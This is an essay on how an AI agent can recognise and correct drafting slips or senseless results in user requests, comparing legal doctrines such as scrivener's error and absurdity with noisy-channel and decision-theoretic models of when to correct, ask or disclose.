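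*Chartbrook* also shows that judges can disagree about whether a mistake is clear. Three judges read the formula literally, while six found the mistake clear enough to correct, which made a difference of about £3.6 million between the two companies. Lord Hoffmann conceded that a reading which seems merely odd to one judge may seem commercially absurd to another, and that no statement of principle can prevent this. An agent should be similarly cautious when it is convinced that something is an obvious slip. One easy check is to have a second reader, or a separate run of the model, propose a correction without seeing the first. Disagreement would show that the correction is not clear, though agreement would be weak evidence if both share the same blind spots.

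Lord Hoffmann also warned that a term is not a mistake just because it favours one side too much, since an outsider cannot tell whether it was agreed in exchange for a concession elsewhere or was simply a bad bargain. The missing €700 on the consultant's invoice could be such a concession. The language and structure of the contract settled the doubt in *Chartbrook*, but the invoice has no such structure, so the agent would have to look elsewhere for the answer.

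### Patents

A patent's numbered claims define what competitors may not make or do without permission. Competitors have to rely on that wording, so American courts set a stricter test for correcting it. In *Novo Industries v. Micro Molds* (2003), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that a court may correct a claim only if the correction is not open to reasonable debate and nothing in the patent office's file suggests another interpretation. *Federal Circuit Reinforces Standard for Judicial Correction of Patent Error* (2025), by lawyers at Morgan Lewis, lists the same two requirements.

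The claim in *Novo* concerned a mechanism for window blinds and described a part "formed on a rotatable with said support finger". The phrase is obviously wrong, but the drafter might have meant "on *and* rotatable with" or might have left out a noun after "rotatable". The trial court chose the first correction. The Federal Circuit held the claim invalid because it could not know which correction was right, even though the error itself was certain.

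In the Federal Circuit's *Canatex Completion Solutions, Inc. v. Wellmatics, LLC* (2025), the patent owner, Canatex, succeeded. Its patent covers a coupling for tools lowered into oil and gas wells. National Law Review's *Claim Construction* (2025) describes the coupling as having a first part further down the well and a second part nearer the surface. If the first part gets stuck, the operator can release it and pull up the second. The claims referred to "the connection profile of the second part", and Canatex said that "second" should have been "first".

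Bradley's *When Courts Can Fix Patent Claim Errors* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the trial court's reasons for refusing to make the change. The phrase appeared in all three independent claims, once in the abstract and twice in the description, which suggested that the drafter had chosen it deliberately. A different correction was also possible. A claim normally introduces a component with "a" and refers back to it with "the", so the drafter may have meant to introduce a new connection profile on the second part and written "the" instead of "a". Canatex had also never asked the patent office to correct the text, which made the error look less evident.

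The Federal Circuit reversed the decision. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Reverses Indefiniteness Ruling Since Claims Meet ‘Demanding’ Standard for Judicial Correction* (2025) quotes its finding that there was "only one correction that is reasonable" on the evidence of the patent and its file. The correction has to be the only reasonable one, not the only conceivable one. Someone can nearly always imagine a second correction, so a test that ruled out every conceivable alternative would almost never allow one. The repetition is not strong evidence of intention, because drafters commonly copy wording from one part of a document into another, including any slip in it. If the consultant had pasted Q3_forcast.xlsx into the request three times, an agent would be looking at one slip, not three independent signs that such a file exists.

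*Chef America v. Lamb-Weston* (2004) is harder to reconcile with *Canatex*. The patent described a method of making dough products that included heating the dough "to" a temperature between about 400 and 850 degrees Fahrenheit. Those are oven temperatures, and dough that reached them would burn to a crisp. Chef America argued that "to" should mean "at", so that the range referred to the oven. The Federal Circuit held that "to" is an ordinary word with a clear meaning and that courts do not redraft claims, even to avoid a senseless result. Lamb-Weston did not heat its dough that far, so it had not infringed.

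Chef America would probably have had a good case under the test in *Chartbrook*. Anyone who has baked can see the mistake, and "at" is the natural correction. The dough claim reads smoothly, whereas the coupling claim in *Canatex* refers back to something it never introduced. That difference resembles Judge Bybee's idea that a text must be visibly broken before a court may correct it. The better justification for refusing the correction is that competitors plan their products around the printed claims, and that the company asking for the correction had written the claim itself. Competitors seldom rely on a user's request in this way. An agent that reads "bake the dough to 200 degrees" in a recipe it is carrying out has no competitor to protect, so it should set the oven to 200 degrees.

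### Wrong refusals

All of these tests are meant to stop courts from making wrong corrections. Doerfler objects that the American standard for statutes considers only that risk. A court can misread a statute by finding a slip where there is none, or just as badly by applying a real slip as if the legislature had meant it. A rule that permits corrections only when the error is absolutely clear makes the first mistake rare but ignores the second, so courts that follow it will leave many probable errors in place and, to that extent, systematically get the law wrong.

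Doerfler's main example is *King v. Burwell* (US Supreme Court, 2015). The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance on an exchange "established by the State", but many states had left the federal government to set up theirs. Opponents of the Act argued that people in those states could not receive the credits, which would have wrecked the scheme. Doerfler considers the phrase a likely scrivener's error, though not an absolutely clear one. In his view, the challenge failed only because six justices were willing to accept an implausible argument about what the text meant. If he is right, the strict standard did not prevent the correction but led the justices to present it as interpretation. The opinion then has the main drawback of a silent correction, because its readers would learn that the phrase was ambiguous when it was more likely badly drafted.

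Judge Bybee's dissent gives the standard reply that courts must not rewrite laws. Congress passed particular words and the President signed them, so an unelected court that substitutes others is doing the legislature's job. If Congress made a mistake, it can pass an amendment. Once courts start repairing statutes, Congress has to anticipate their repairs when it drafts, and citizens can no longer rely on what they read. Costello quotes a related point from the legal blogger Howard Bashman. When Congress changes a law, the printed text changes too, but when a court changes it, the old words stay in the statute book and mislead anyone who does not know the ruling.

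The three judges who had made the correction replied that their job was to find out what Congress intended. Quoting an earlier decision of their own court, they wrote that the plain-meaning rule does not require "an artificially induced sense of amnesia about the purpose of legislation". They said the illogical literal result was only evidence that Congress had meant something else, not their reason for changing the word. Their decision therefore falls under the scrivener's-error doctrine rather than the rule about absurd results, which can apply even when a legislature chose its words on purpose.

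Judge Bybee's reply gives good reasons to think that wrongly correcting a statute does more harm than wrongly refusing to correct it. A wrong correction misstates the law and damages people's trust in the text, and even a right correction damages that trust somewhat. But wrong refusals also do harm, as Doerfler argued. Bybee's reasons support a high threshold for correction, but ignoring wrong refusals altogether needs a further defence, which the dissent does not give.

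The reasons for strictness are weaker for an agent. The person who wrote the request is also the person whose intention counts, so restoring their meaning does not usurp a legislature's power. Other people have seldom relied on the wording of a request, although they may later rely on what the agent produces from it, such as the invoice. The agent can answer Bashman's complaint by disclosing the correction, so that the only reader of the original text knows it has changed. Doerfler's objection is therefore stronger for agents than for courts. An agent that corrected only what was absolutely clear would not attach Q3_forecast.xlsx, because there is a slight chance that a file with the misspelled name exists elsewhere.

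### The consultant's request

The two-part test of *Chartbrook*, with the word "reasonable" taken from the patent cases, is the most useful version for an agent. Under it, an agent can correct a slip if something has clearly gone wrong and only one correction is reasonable.

The misspelled filename is a clear enough slip to correct, because the folder holds only one close match and few people misspell a word on purpose. To avoid an oversight like the Ninth Circuit's, which missed the 30-day rule, the agent should still search the other places it can reach before deciding that no file has the misspelled name. Lord Nicholls's third condition concerns the substance of the correction, not its exact words, so an agent that is sure which spreadsheet the user wants doesn't need to know how they would have typed the name.

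The date has the same problem as the claim in *Novo*. The error is certain, but Monday 14 and Tuesday 15 December are both reasonable corrections. One might argue for the Tuesday because people take more care over a date than over a weekday, or for the Monday because people plan their weeks by weekday. Both arguments are plausible, so the correction is open to reasonable debate. Under Lord Hoffmann's second qualification, the agent can use the client's messages to settle the point. If they favour the Tuesday, it could write "Tuesday 15 December" and tell the user that it had changed the weekday.

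The invoice is a weaker case for correction because both parts of the test are in doubt. There may be a discount, and any of the three figures could be the wrong one. The total isn't necessarily wrong just because people calculate it from the other two figures. €4,200 is exactly 12 days at €350, and also exactly 14 days at €300. A random slip in arithmetic would not often produce a figure that fits so neatly, so the total may be left over from an earlier version of the invoice with a different number of days or a different rate. Even if it is, the agent still can't tell which figures the user now wants.

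The parties' negotiations are the evidence most likely to help show whether a contract contains a slip, but in *Chartbrook* the House of Lords kept to the rule that English judges may not use them to interpret it. The dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal had thought that the negotiations decisively confirmed Persimmon's reading. The rule exists because a formal contract is meant to end arguments about what the parties said beforehand. A request to an agent isn't meant to do that, so the agent may use any earlier messages it can read.

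The deletion rule falls outside the doctrine, because it is a mistaken plan and not a slip.

The main difference between a court and an agent is that a court usually cannot ask the author what they meant. Congress does not answer questions from judges, and it took about four years to replace "less" with "more". In a private dispute the author may be in the courtroom, but by then they have money at stake, so what Canatex says in 2022 about a word in its patent is not a neutral report of what the drafter intended. A user asked about the date has no reason to misreport what they meant, and their answer settles the matter even if they have changed their mind since writing.

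A court that finds a clear error with no clear correction has to apply the defective words or hold them invalid, and either result can make one side lose its case. When a request fails the test, an agent can leave the email unsent and ask whether the user meant Monday or Tuesday. It therefore has less reason than a judge to make a doubtful correction or to carry out a doubtful text as written. The agent's position is closest to a court's when it cannot ask, for example because it is working overnight and the email has to go out before the user wakes up. It then has to decide on the evidence it has, although it can explain the next morning what it did, and some of its corrections, unlike most judgments, will be easy to reverse.

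## When the words are deliberate but the result is senseless: the absurdity doctrine

When a court corrects a scrivener's error, it restores what the author meant to write. The absurdity doctrine covers cases where the author wrote the intended words, but applying them gives a result that no reasonable lawmaker could have wanted. The court may then depart from the words even though they are clear. A user request can fail in the same way. Such a request is a kind of mistaken plan that works for most of what its words cover but goes wrong in a case the user did not think of.

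The standard example is a law of Bologna that prescribed the severest punishment for anyone who drew blood in the streets. When a man collapsed there in a fit, a surgeon opened one of his veins, then a common treatment. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf mentioned a judgment that the law did not apply to the surgeon. William Blackstone retold the story in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which generations of American lawyers studied. The law contained no drafting error, but the words "drew blood" covered a medical procedure as well as the street fights that the lawmakers presumably had in mind.

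### The sheriff and the mail carrier

The U.S. Supreme Court drew on this example in deciding *United States v. Kirby* (1868). An Act of 1825 set a fine of up to $100 for anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed or delayed the mail or its carrier. In February 1867 a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby boarded a steamboat carrying mail from Louisville to Cincinnati and arrested a mail carrier, Farris, whom a grand jury had indicted for murder. Federal prosecutors charged Kirby and his helpers with obstructing the mail. They could point to an 1810 ruling against an innkeeper who had detained the mail horses over the cost of their keep. The statute in that case used the same words, and the judge had stressed that it contained no exceptions.

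Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, answered that all laws should receive "a sensible construction". Courts should presume that the legislature intended an exception where general words would lead to injustice, oppression or an absurd consequence. He cited a medieval English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison. It did not apply to a prisoner who escaped from a burning jail, because he should not be hanged for saving his own life.

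Field was more careful than these examples suggest. He also relied on the wording, reading "knowingly and wilfully" to exclude people whose lawful acts happen to delay the mail. His exception was narrow. A sheriff who arrested the carrier over an ordinary civil lawsuit would have had no defence, because public policy protected people in public service from such arrests while on duty. Field thought a late delivery did much less harm than making a mail carrier immune from arrest for murder.

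*The Inconvenience Doctrine* (Prakash, 2026) finds that eighteenth-century lawyers routinely argued that a reading must be wrong because it would do harm. In principle, they did so only when the wording, context, subject and purpose left the meaning uncertain. Prakash suspects that some noticed the harm first and found the uncertainty afterwards, but he also points out that a bad consequence can be a good reason to doubt one's first reading. An agent can likewise treat a bad consequence as a reason to reread the request and the messages around it before concluding that the user has asked for something senseless.

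Levin, Segal and Stanford (2019) distinguish using absurdity to choose between two possible readings from using it to nullify clear text. Most of the controversy is about the second use.

### One day late

In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a filing deadline as written, although the result was harsh. Four people owned ten mining claims worth several million dollars on federal land in Nevada. A 1976 Act required them to file a notice every year "prior to December 31" and treated a claim as abandoned if its owner missed the deadline. They filed on 31 December 1980, one day late. According to one of their employees, officials at the local Bureau of Land Management had said this would be in time. A 1978 Bureau pamphlet gave the same wrong date. The following April, the Bureau declared the claims void. Many miners in this position could have claimed the land again,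 but a 1955 Act ruled that out for the gravel and building material these owners extracted.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the owners had filed a day late. He accepted that a court may depart from a literal reading that is plainly at odds with what the drafters intended. But nearly any deadline would have helped the government clear out dead claims equally well, so nobody could show that Congress must have meant a different date. A court that excused one day would also have no principled reason to refuse ten. Marshall counted at least 14 federal provisions with the words "prior to December 31", and saw no way to decide which of them a court should read flexibly.

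Justice John Paul Stevens, in a dissent that Justice William Brennan joined, called the wording a scrivener's error by someone who meant the end of the calendar year. Nobody had suggested a rational basis for leaving out a single day. The same section had another evident slip, "on a detailed report", where only "or" made sense. Since 1982 the Bureau had accepted mailed notices as late as 19 January if they were postmarked on time, so it had little need to receive them by 30 December. Many other owners had misread the date. According to a letter from the Bureau's Utah office, the Bureau had voided well over 1,400 claims in about five years because their owners filed on 31 December.

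Stevens was probably right about what the drafter meant. But people can meet a deadline of 30 December, though odd, without real hardship, and the owners could have filed a day earlier. The surgeon, by contrast, could not have treated his patient without breaking the law as written.

Marshall's argument applies to many things that users write. Someone who wants a reminder at 6:50, or 17 copies of a handout, may have no reason that an agent could discover, and doesn't need one. An arbitrary choice is not absurd just because another would have seemed more natural. When the wording of a deadline is doubtful, an agent that sees it early enough can satisfy both readings, an option the justices lacked. If a user asks it to file a form "before 31 December", for example, it can file on the 30th.

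### Hidden bargains

Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, attacks the inference behind *Kirby*. Because legislatures have limited time and foresight, the doctrine assumes that if clear words produce a result contrary to widely shared values, the legislature cannot have foreseen that result and would have avoided it if it had. Manning objects that an odd phrase may have been needed to win the last few votes, for reasons that nobody can now reconstruct, so a court that corrects it may undo the compromise that got the law passed. He would let courts set aside a text only when the legislature's action violates the Constitution (quoted in Huang, 2024, *Rationalizing "Absurdity"*).

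According to Huang, most critics focus on the vagueness of the word "absurd". Judges disagree about how unreasonable a result must be to qualify, so a judge may call a result absurd when they merely dislike it. Dove (2019) argues in *Absurdity in Disguise* that judges now seldom invoke the doctrine openly and instead find an ambiguity in clear text when they want to avoid its result. Doerfler's account of *King v. Burwell* describes something similar.

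Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, replies that Manning relies on a contested economic theory that treats lawmaking as a market where self-interested groups compete for resources. In Staszewski's view, courts should presume that a law serves the common good, and they further that good when they make an exception for circumstances the legislature did not anticipate. Such circumstances will keep arising. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that Congress often chooses general language so that a statute will cover situations nobody can foresee. Language that broad will also cover some situations Congress would have exempted.

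Cross (2019), in *The Staffer's Error Doctrine*, interviewed current and former congressional staff and found that staff write the text of bills and members rarely review it. Members usually learn what a bill is for from short memos and briefings, which some offices limit to a page. An odd phrase is therefore less likely to record a deal that the members themselves struck, though staff can bargain over wording on their behalf. Selby, in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains*, adds that supporters of the bargain argument have not explained why the Constitution would require courts to preserve every compromise as fully as possible.

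Manning's argument seems strongest when the law produces the strange result in ordinary cases, because those are the cases people bargain over. It is much weaker for the surgeon, because although someone might have blocked the Bologna law until it covered surgeons, it is far more likely that nobody thought of them.

### What textualists can accept

Textualists hold that judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words, not look for what the lawmakers privately intended. Gold (2006) notes in *Absurd results, scrivener's errors, and statutory interpretation* that many people therefore consider both the absurdity and the scrivener's-error doctrines inconsistent with textualism. Gold disagrees in part. According to Huang's summary, he thinks textualists can accept the absurdity doctrine where the plain meaning contradicts any reasonable notion of Congress's "objectified" intent, which is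 the intent a reasonable reader would attribute to the legislature from the law itself. The same reasoning would allow judges to correct a slip that any reasonable reader can see.

Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, both committed textualists, kept a narrow version of the doctrine. In *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction*, they allow a court to disregard a provision, or correct it as an error, if the result would otherwise be one that "no reasonable person could approve". The correction must be "textually simple", which in practice means that changing or adding a word or phrase would fix the text. The Ninth Circuit's replacement of "less" with "more" was simple enough, but it would probably fail the first condition, because the literal rule, though odd, was workable.

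The surgeon has the opposite problem, because no reasonable person would approve of punishing him but no obvious word is missing from the law. The court has to invent an exception for medical treatment and decide whether it covers barbers, who also let blood, or a bystander with a penknife. A strict follower of Scalia and Garner could still help the surgeon by arguing that "drew blood" in a law about public order means an act of violence, much as Field relied partly on the word "wilfully".

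Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, doubts that Scalia and Garner's position is consistent. They deny that legislatures intend anything beyond enacting a text, but it is hard to see how a court could recognise an error without supposing that somebody intended something else.

### From a legislature to a single user

The last difficulty disappears when one person writes a request. In *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, Fallon (2019) observes that people in conversation work out what a speaker means largely by inferring what they intended to communicate, but that a legislature is not a single speaker with such intentions. A user is a single speaker, so they usually had something definite in mind, even if the agent doesn't know what it was.

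Manning's hidden bargain is also mostly absent from user requests, except when the user passes on words that several people have agreed, such as a contract clause or a company's rule on how long to keep records. Other requests may have private reasons behind them. A user may book a hotel 40 kilometres from a conference because her sister lives near the hotel, or send an invoice for one cent to test a payment system. An agent that sees only the request is no more able to reconstruct these reasons than a court is to reconstruct a deal made in a committee room.

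Huang proposes a stricter test, in which courts would count a result against a reading only if it could not plausibly serve any legitimate aim of government. An agent applying the same test would ask whether the result could serve any plausible aim of the user. Private people have so many possible aims that few requests would fail this test on their wording alone.

An agent also has more reason to trust its own sense of what is absurd when it knows the material well. Sunstein argues in *Avoiding Absurdity?* that regulatory agencies may depart from literal text in some cases where courts should not, because agencies understand the field and can tell whether a departure would disrupt the rest of the scheme. An AI agent that has just opened a folder has almost none of that knowledge, but it would have some after keeping the folder in order for a year.

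### A folder cleared after midnight

Suppose a user writes "delete everything in /reports older than today" at 00:30 on a Tuesday. The folder contains the quarterly report, which the user saved an hour earlier, on Monday. The user wrote every word as intended, but the report is dated Monday, so the instruction covers it.

In the first version the agent has no other information. People seldom spend an evening on a report and then delete it an hour later, so the literal result looks senseless. The user may have forgotten that midnight had passed, or may think of "today" as lasting until they go to bed. But they may also have emailed the report to the board and want the folder empty. The agent can delete the files from Sunday and earlier, which the request covers on any reading, and leave the rest. It should say that the quarterly report and the other files from Monday count as "older than today"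 by the calendar, and ask whether to delete them too.

The agent has to ask about Monday's other files too, because it doesn't know how wide an exception the user would want. If the user forgot about midnight, everything from Monday should probably stay, but if they overlooked only the report, the drafts from Monday morning can go. Field could decide that his exception covered arrests for murder and not civil lawsuits, but an agent has no authority to decide how wide the user's exception is.

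In the second version, the user had written ten minutes earlier: "The quarterly report is with the board and the final copy is in the archive, so last night's file in /reports can go with the rest." The agent checks the archive, finds the copy and deletes everything dated before Tuesday. It doesn't need to ask about last night's file, because the user has already said it can go. If the archive turned out to be empty, the user would have been wrong about the fact that made the deletion safe, and the agent should ask before deleting the file.

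That message settles the matter because it shows that the user knows the particular fact that made the request look senseless. "Delete everything, I'm sure" would not settle it, since a user who had not noticed the time could be just as sure. The user saved the report personally, but that shows only that they know the file exists, not that they realise the instruction covers it.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by reading the words more carefully. If the user is in Tokyo and the server is set to Greenwich time, it is 9:30 on Tuesday morning for the user, who saved the report an hour earlier, also on Tuesday. "Today" naturally means the user's day, so the request does not cover the report and the agent doesn't need to make an exception for it.

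### When to ask, and when absurdity is enough

An agent has good grounds to ask the user when the literal result would defeat an aim it can point to in the request, the messages or the files' recent history, and nothing shows that the user has noticed. The grounds are stronger if the fact that causes the conflict is new, because the user may have made the plan before it arose. They are also stronger if the affected item differs from the others the request covers, such as a report finished an hour ago among thirty old ones. The agent's inability to think of a reason for the request is weak evidence of an error by itself, as the odd deadline in *Locke* suggests.

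Occasionally an absurd result is enough to justify a correction. If a user asks an agent to email everyone in the office about Anna's surprise party, the agent can leave Anna off the list, because the request itself shows the aim and only that exception would serve it. Exempting customers who merely share a surname would not repair the surname rule. The words catch them by accident, as they do the surgeon, but the rule would still delete both copies of every true duplicate.

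Most senseless results resemble the report more than Anna's party. The evidence counts against deleting the report, but it doesn't point to a particular correction as it does with the misspelled filename, because it doesn't establish that the user wants to keep the report or what else they would keep. Keeping the report without telling the user could also do harm. If the user was clearing the folder to give a client access in the morning, the client would find the quarterly report there while the user believed it was gone.

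## Choosing a response by probability and cost

The legal tests depend mainly on how clear a slip is. An agent also has to consider what happens if its correction is wrong, from a wasted minute to a lost client. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, combines the two. For each possible response, the agent multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the response with the lowest total. The probabilities and costs for the consultant's request in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

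### How likely a correction is to be right

The usual way to estimate this comes from spelling correction. The noisy-channel model treats a text as a message that has passed through a channel that sometimes garbles it. The reader sees only what came out and has to infer what went in. Each thing the writer might have meant gets two numbers: how likely the writer was to mean it in the first place (the prior), and how likely someone who meant it was to write these words (the error likelihood). The probability of an intention, given the words, is proportional to their product:

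P(intention | words) ∝ P(intention) × P(words | intention)

Dividing each product by the sum of all of them turns the products into probabilities.

How likely an error is depends on which mistakes people tend to make. *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (Damerau, 1964) assumed that a word missing from the dictionary contained at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or two swapped letters. In a test on garbled text, Damerau's method found the right word for over 95% of such errors. *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces* (Durham, Lamb and Saxe, 1982) cites his work for the claim that these four kinds cover more than 80% of spelling errors, and reports 83% in its own data from an email program. Q3_forcast.xlsx is missing one letter, so it contains a very common kind of error.

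*A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes a program that uses two probabilities to choose a correction. It estimated the prior, or how likely each word was, from the word's frequency in 44 million words of news reports. It estimated the error likelihood, or how likely each typing mistake was, from how often typists had made it. The program was tested on 329 misspellings that had two possible corrections and for which at least two of three human judges agreed on one of them. It chose the same word as those judges in 87% of cases, compared with 80% without the prior and 75% without the error likelihood.

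Suppose the consultant's folder also holds an older version, Q3_forecast_old.xlsx. People usually send clients the current version, so the agent gives the current file a prior of 0.90 and the old one 0.10. Someone who meant the current file only dropped a letter, which might happen once in 100 times, so the likelihood is 0.01. If they meant the old file, they also left off "_old". If one person in 20 does that, the likelihood is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005.

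| What the user meant | Prior | Error likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_forecast.xlsx | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.994 |
| Q3_forecast_old.xlsx | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.006 |

This calculation leaves out the slight chance that a file with the misspelled name exists on another machine. Anyone who meant that file would almost certainly write its name this way, so the error likelihood is close to 1. Even with a prior of one in 1,000, the product is 0.001, a ninth of the leading candidate's. Including this possibility lowers the probability of Q3_forecast.xlsx from 0.994 to about 0.90. If the agent searches the other places it can reach and finds nothing, the probability returns to 0.994.

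Kernighan and colleagues had the same problem. Their program received only words that a spelling checker had rejected, and the judges thought about a fifth of these were correct. The 87% figure excludes those cases, so it overstates how well the program would have done if it had replaced every rejected word.

Sometimes several corrections remain plausible, as with the consultant's date. Kukich, in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, gives the example of "ater", which could stand for "after", "later", "alter", "water" or "ate". Kernighan and colleagues' program gave "acress" a 45% chance of being "acres", 37% for "actress" and 18% for "across". The sentence was about a "stellar and versatile acress", so "actress" was probably right, but the program processed each word in isolation.

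The consultant's invoice is a similar case. Suppose the agent has read the mail and ruled out a discount, so one of the three figures must be wrong. It might assign a probability of 0.5 that the total should be €4,900, 0.3 that the number of days should be 12, and 0.2 that the rate should be €300. Although the agent is certain there is an error, its most likely correction has only a 50% chance of being right.

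### How people read implausible sentences

People seem to make similar inferences when they read. In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (2013), Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi showed participants sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked, for example, whether the daughter had received anything. A participant who said yes had mentally put back the missing "to".

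*Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants departed from the literal meaning 30% to 50% of the time when adding or removing one small word would make the sentence plausible. They did so less than 10% of the time with "The ball kicked the girl", whose literal meaning is no more sensible but which takes a larger change to repair. Likewise, an agent should not correct a request just because another request would have made more sense. The user must also have been reasonably likely to write the actual request when they meant the other one.

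MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* reports that participants also more readily believed a word had been left out than that one had been added. This fits the model, because a writer can leave out only the words that were there but could insert any word in the language, so each particular insertion is improbable. By the same reasoning, a user who writes Q3_forecast_old.xlsx almost certainly wants the old file, because hardly anyone types "_old" by accident.

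Participants also took nonsensical sentences more literally when the experiment included more of them. In a later experiment that Zhan and colleagues describe, listeners took implausible sentences less literally if the speaker had a foreign accent, apparently because they expected more mistakes. An agent could likewise correct more readily when a user has dictated a message from a train and less readily when the user often has unusual wishes.

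Researchers disagree about whether such readings come from inferring an error or from reading hastily. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found that German readers rarely swapped two nouns to make sense of a sentence when they only had to answer a question about it, but often did so when asked to correct implausible sentences. Bader and Meng suggest that the instruction changed how likely readers thought it was that the writer meant the implausible sentence. That would also help explain why the models in ConInstruct began to query sound requests once they were told to look for conflicts.

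The participants in these experiments lost nothing if they guessed wrong. Their answers show roughly how people judge what a writer meant, but not how sure to be before sending a file based on that judgment.

### When a query is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program. LookOut read the email that a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it opened the calendar, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

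Leave asking aside for the moment. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it is the better choice when

*p* × (benefit if wanted) > (1 − *p*) × (harm if unwanted),

which is the same as

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit).

If opening an unwanted calendar does the user 1 unit of harm and opening a wanted one brings 4 units of benefit, LookOut should open it whenever *p* is above 0.2. The threshold is higher for a user deep in other work, who is more annoyed by an unwanted window, and lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more if the program fails to help. Doerfler in effect objects that the strict standard for statutes leaves out the benefit.

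The program can also ask the user. An unwanted question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, asking is slower than going ahead. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the upper one, and asks in between. Users of LookOut could set both.

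A simplified version works for an agent that suspects a slip and has one correction in mind. Let *p* be the probability that the correction is right, and suppose that otherwise the user meant what they wrote. Following a real slip costs *M*, a wrong correction costs *L*, and a query costs *c*. The expected costs are

- literal execution: *pM*
- query: *c*
- silent correction: (1 − *p*)*L*

The agent should ask rather than carry out the request as written when *p* is above *c*/*M*, and correct rather than ask when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. With *c* = 1, *M* = 10 and *L* = 20, it would carry out the request as written when *p* is at most 0.1, ask when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.95, and correct when *p* is above 0.95.

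The lower threshold matters most for destructive commands. If following the surname rule by mistake would cost 500, the agent should ask if it sees more than a 0.002 chance that the user does not want those rows deleted, even if it has no correction in mind.

Following the request literally fails when the file is misnamed, so the choice is between correcting the name and asking. Suppose asking costs 1, equivalent to a minute of the user's time. If the user only wants a summary of the file, reading the wrong one might cost 5. The agent can then correct the name without asking if the probability that it has the right file is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and here that probability is 0.994. If the file is going to a client, who might see figures meant to stay private, a mistake might cost 500, or a little over eight hours' work. The threshold rises to 0.998, so the agent should ask. Sending the file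 without asking has an expected cost of about 2.8, compared with 1 for asking.

Suppose the agent then finds a message from yesterday in which the user mentions finishing the forecast, and that such a message is ten times as likely if the user wants the current version as if they want the old one. The odds in favour of the current file rise from 180:1 to 1,800:1, a probability of about 0.9994. The expected cost of a wrong correction falls to about 0.3, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

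For the invoice, where *p* is 0.5, correcting without asking makes sense only if a wrong correction would take less than two minutes to put right. An invoice for the wrong amount will nearly always take longer than that, so the agent should ask.

The agent could also avoid choosing a single date. When LookOut could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends this approach generally, because a less precise action that is right can be more useful than a precise one the user has to undo. If the consultant's calendar is free on both days, the agent could offer the client a call on either Monday 14 or Tuesday 15 December and tell the consultant it had done so.

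In 1982, Durham and colleagues suggested a simpler rule, that a program should correct an error without asking if the consequences are reversible and ask first if they are not. In an example they call contrived, a user of their email program types "overwite". The program takes this for "Overwrite", a command that permanently removes deleted messages, but the user meant "dover wite", which prints a file called WITE on a printer named Dover. "Overwrite" is one letter away from what the user typed, while "dover wite" needs both a letter and a space. Even a good estimate of the probabilities would favour the wrong command, so to prevent the mistake the program has to take into account that "Overwrite" can't be undone.

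During their 41-day trial, users accepted a correction in 66% of the cases where the program offered one or more. Some of the rejected corrections may have been right, but the researchers recorded too little to tell, in order to protect people's privacy. If we take 66% as the success rate, the program should have acted without asking only when a wrong correction would cause less than about three times as much trouble as a query. Showing the help text to someone who typed "hlep" easily meets that condition.

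### What disclosure adds

A disclosed correction gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. Suppose they catch it with probability *d*, and that reading the note costs *r*. The expected cost of a disclosed correction is then

*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

In the misnamed file example, *p* is about 0.9 before the agent has searched elsewhere. If the email is going to a colleague and a wrong file costs 20, a silent correction costs 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 on average, while a query costs 1.0. If the user catches four in five wrong corrections and reading the note costs 0.1, a disclosed correction costs 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.5 on average. Disclosed correction therefore has the lowest average cost of the three, even though the agent was not sure enough to correct the file silently.

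The agent can therefore go ahead more often if it discloses what it did. With these costs, a silent correction beats a query only when *p* is above 0.95, but a disclosed correction does when *p* is above 0.775. The next table gives the expected costs for several versions of the consultant's tasks, with *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.1 throughout.

| Task | *p* | *L* | *d* | Silent correction | Query | Disclosed correction |
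|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the file for the user | 0.994 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Send it to a colleague | 0.90 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Send it to the client at once | 0.994 | 500 | 0 | 2.76 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| Send it to the client after a delay | 0.994 | 500 | 0.8 | 2.76 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Send the invoice after a delay | 0.50 | 100 | 0.8 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 10.10 |

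Disclosing a correction can't prevent harm that happens before the user reads the note, as when the client gets the email at once. If the agent holds the email in the outbox for 15 minutes and the user is there to read the note, a disclosed correction becomes a better choice than a query. A delay is not enough for the invoice, because a correction that is wrong half the time leaves too much for the user to catch.

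Silent correction does better by 0.08, or about five seconds of the user's time, when the agent only has to summarise the file. A user who later tries to open Q3_forcast.xlsx could lose more time than that looking for it, so the table only weakly supports silent correction.

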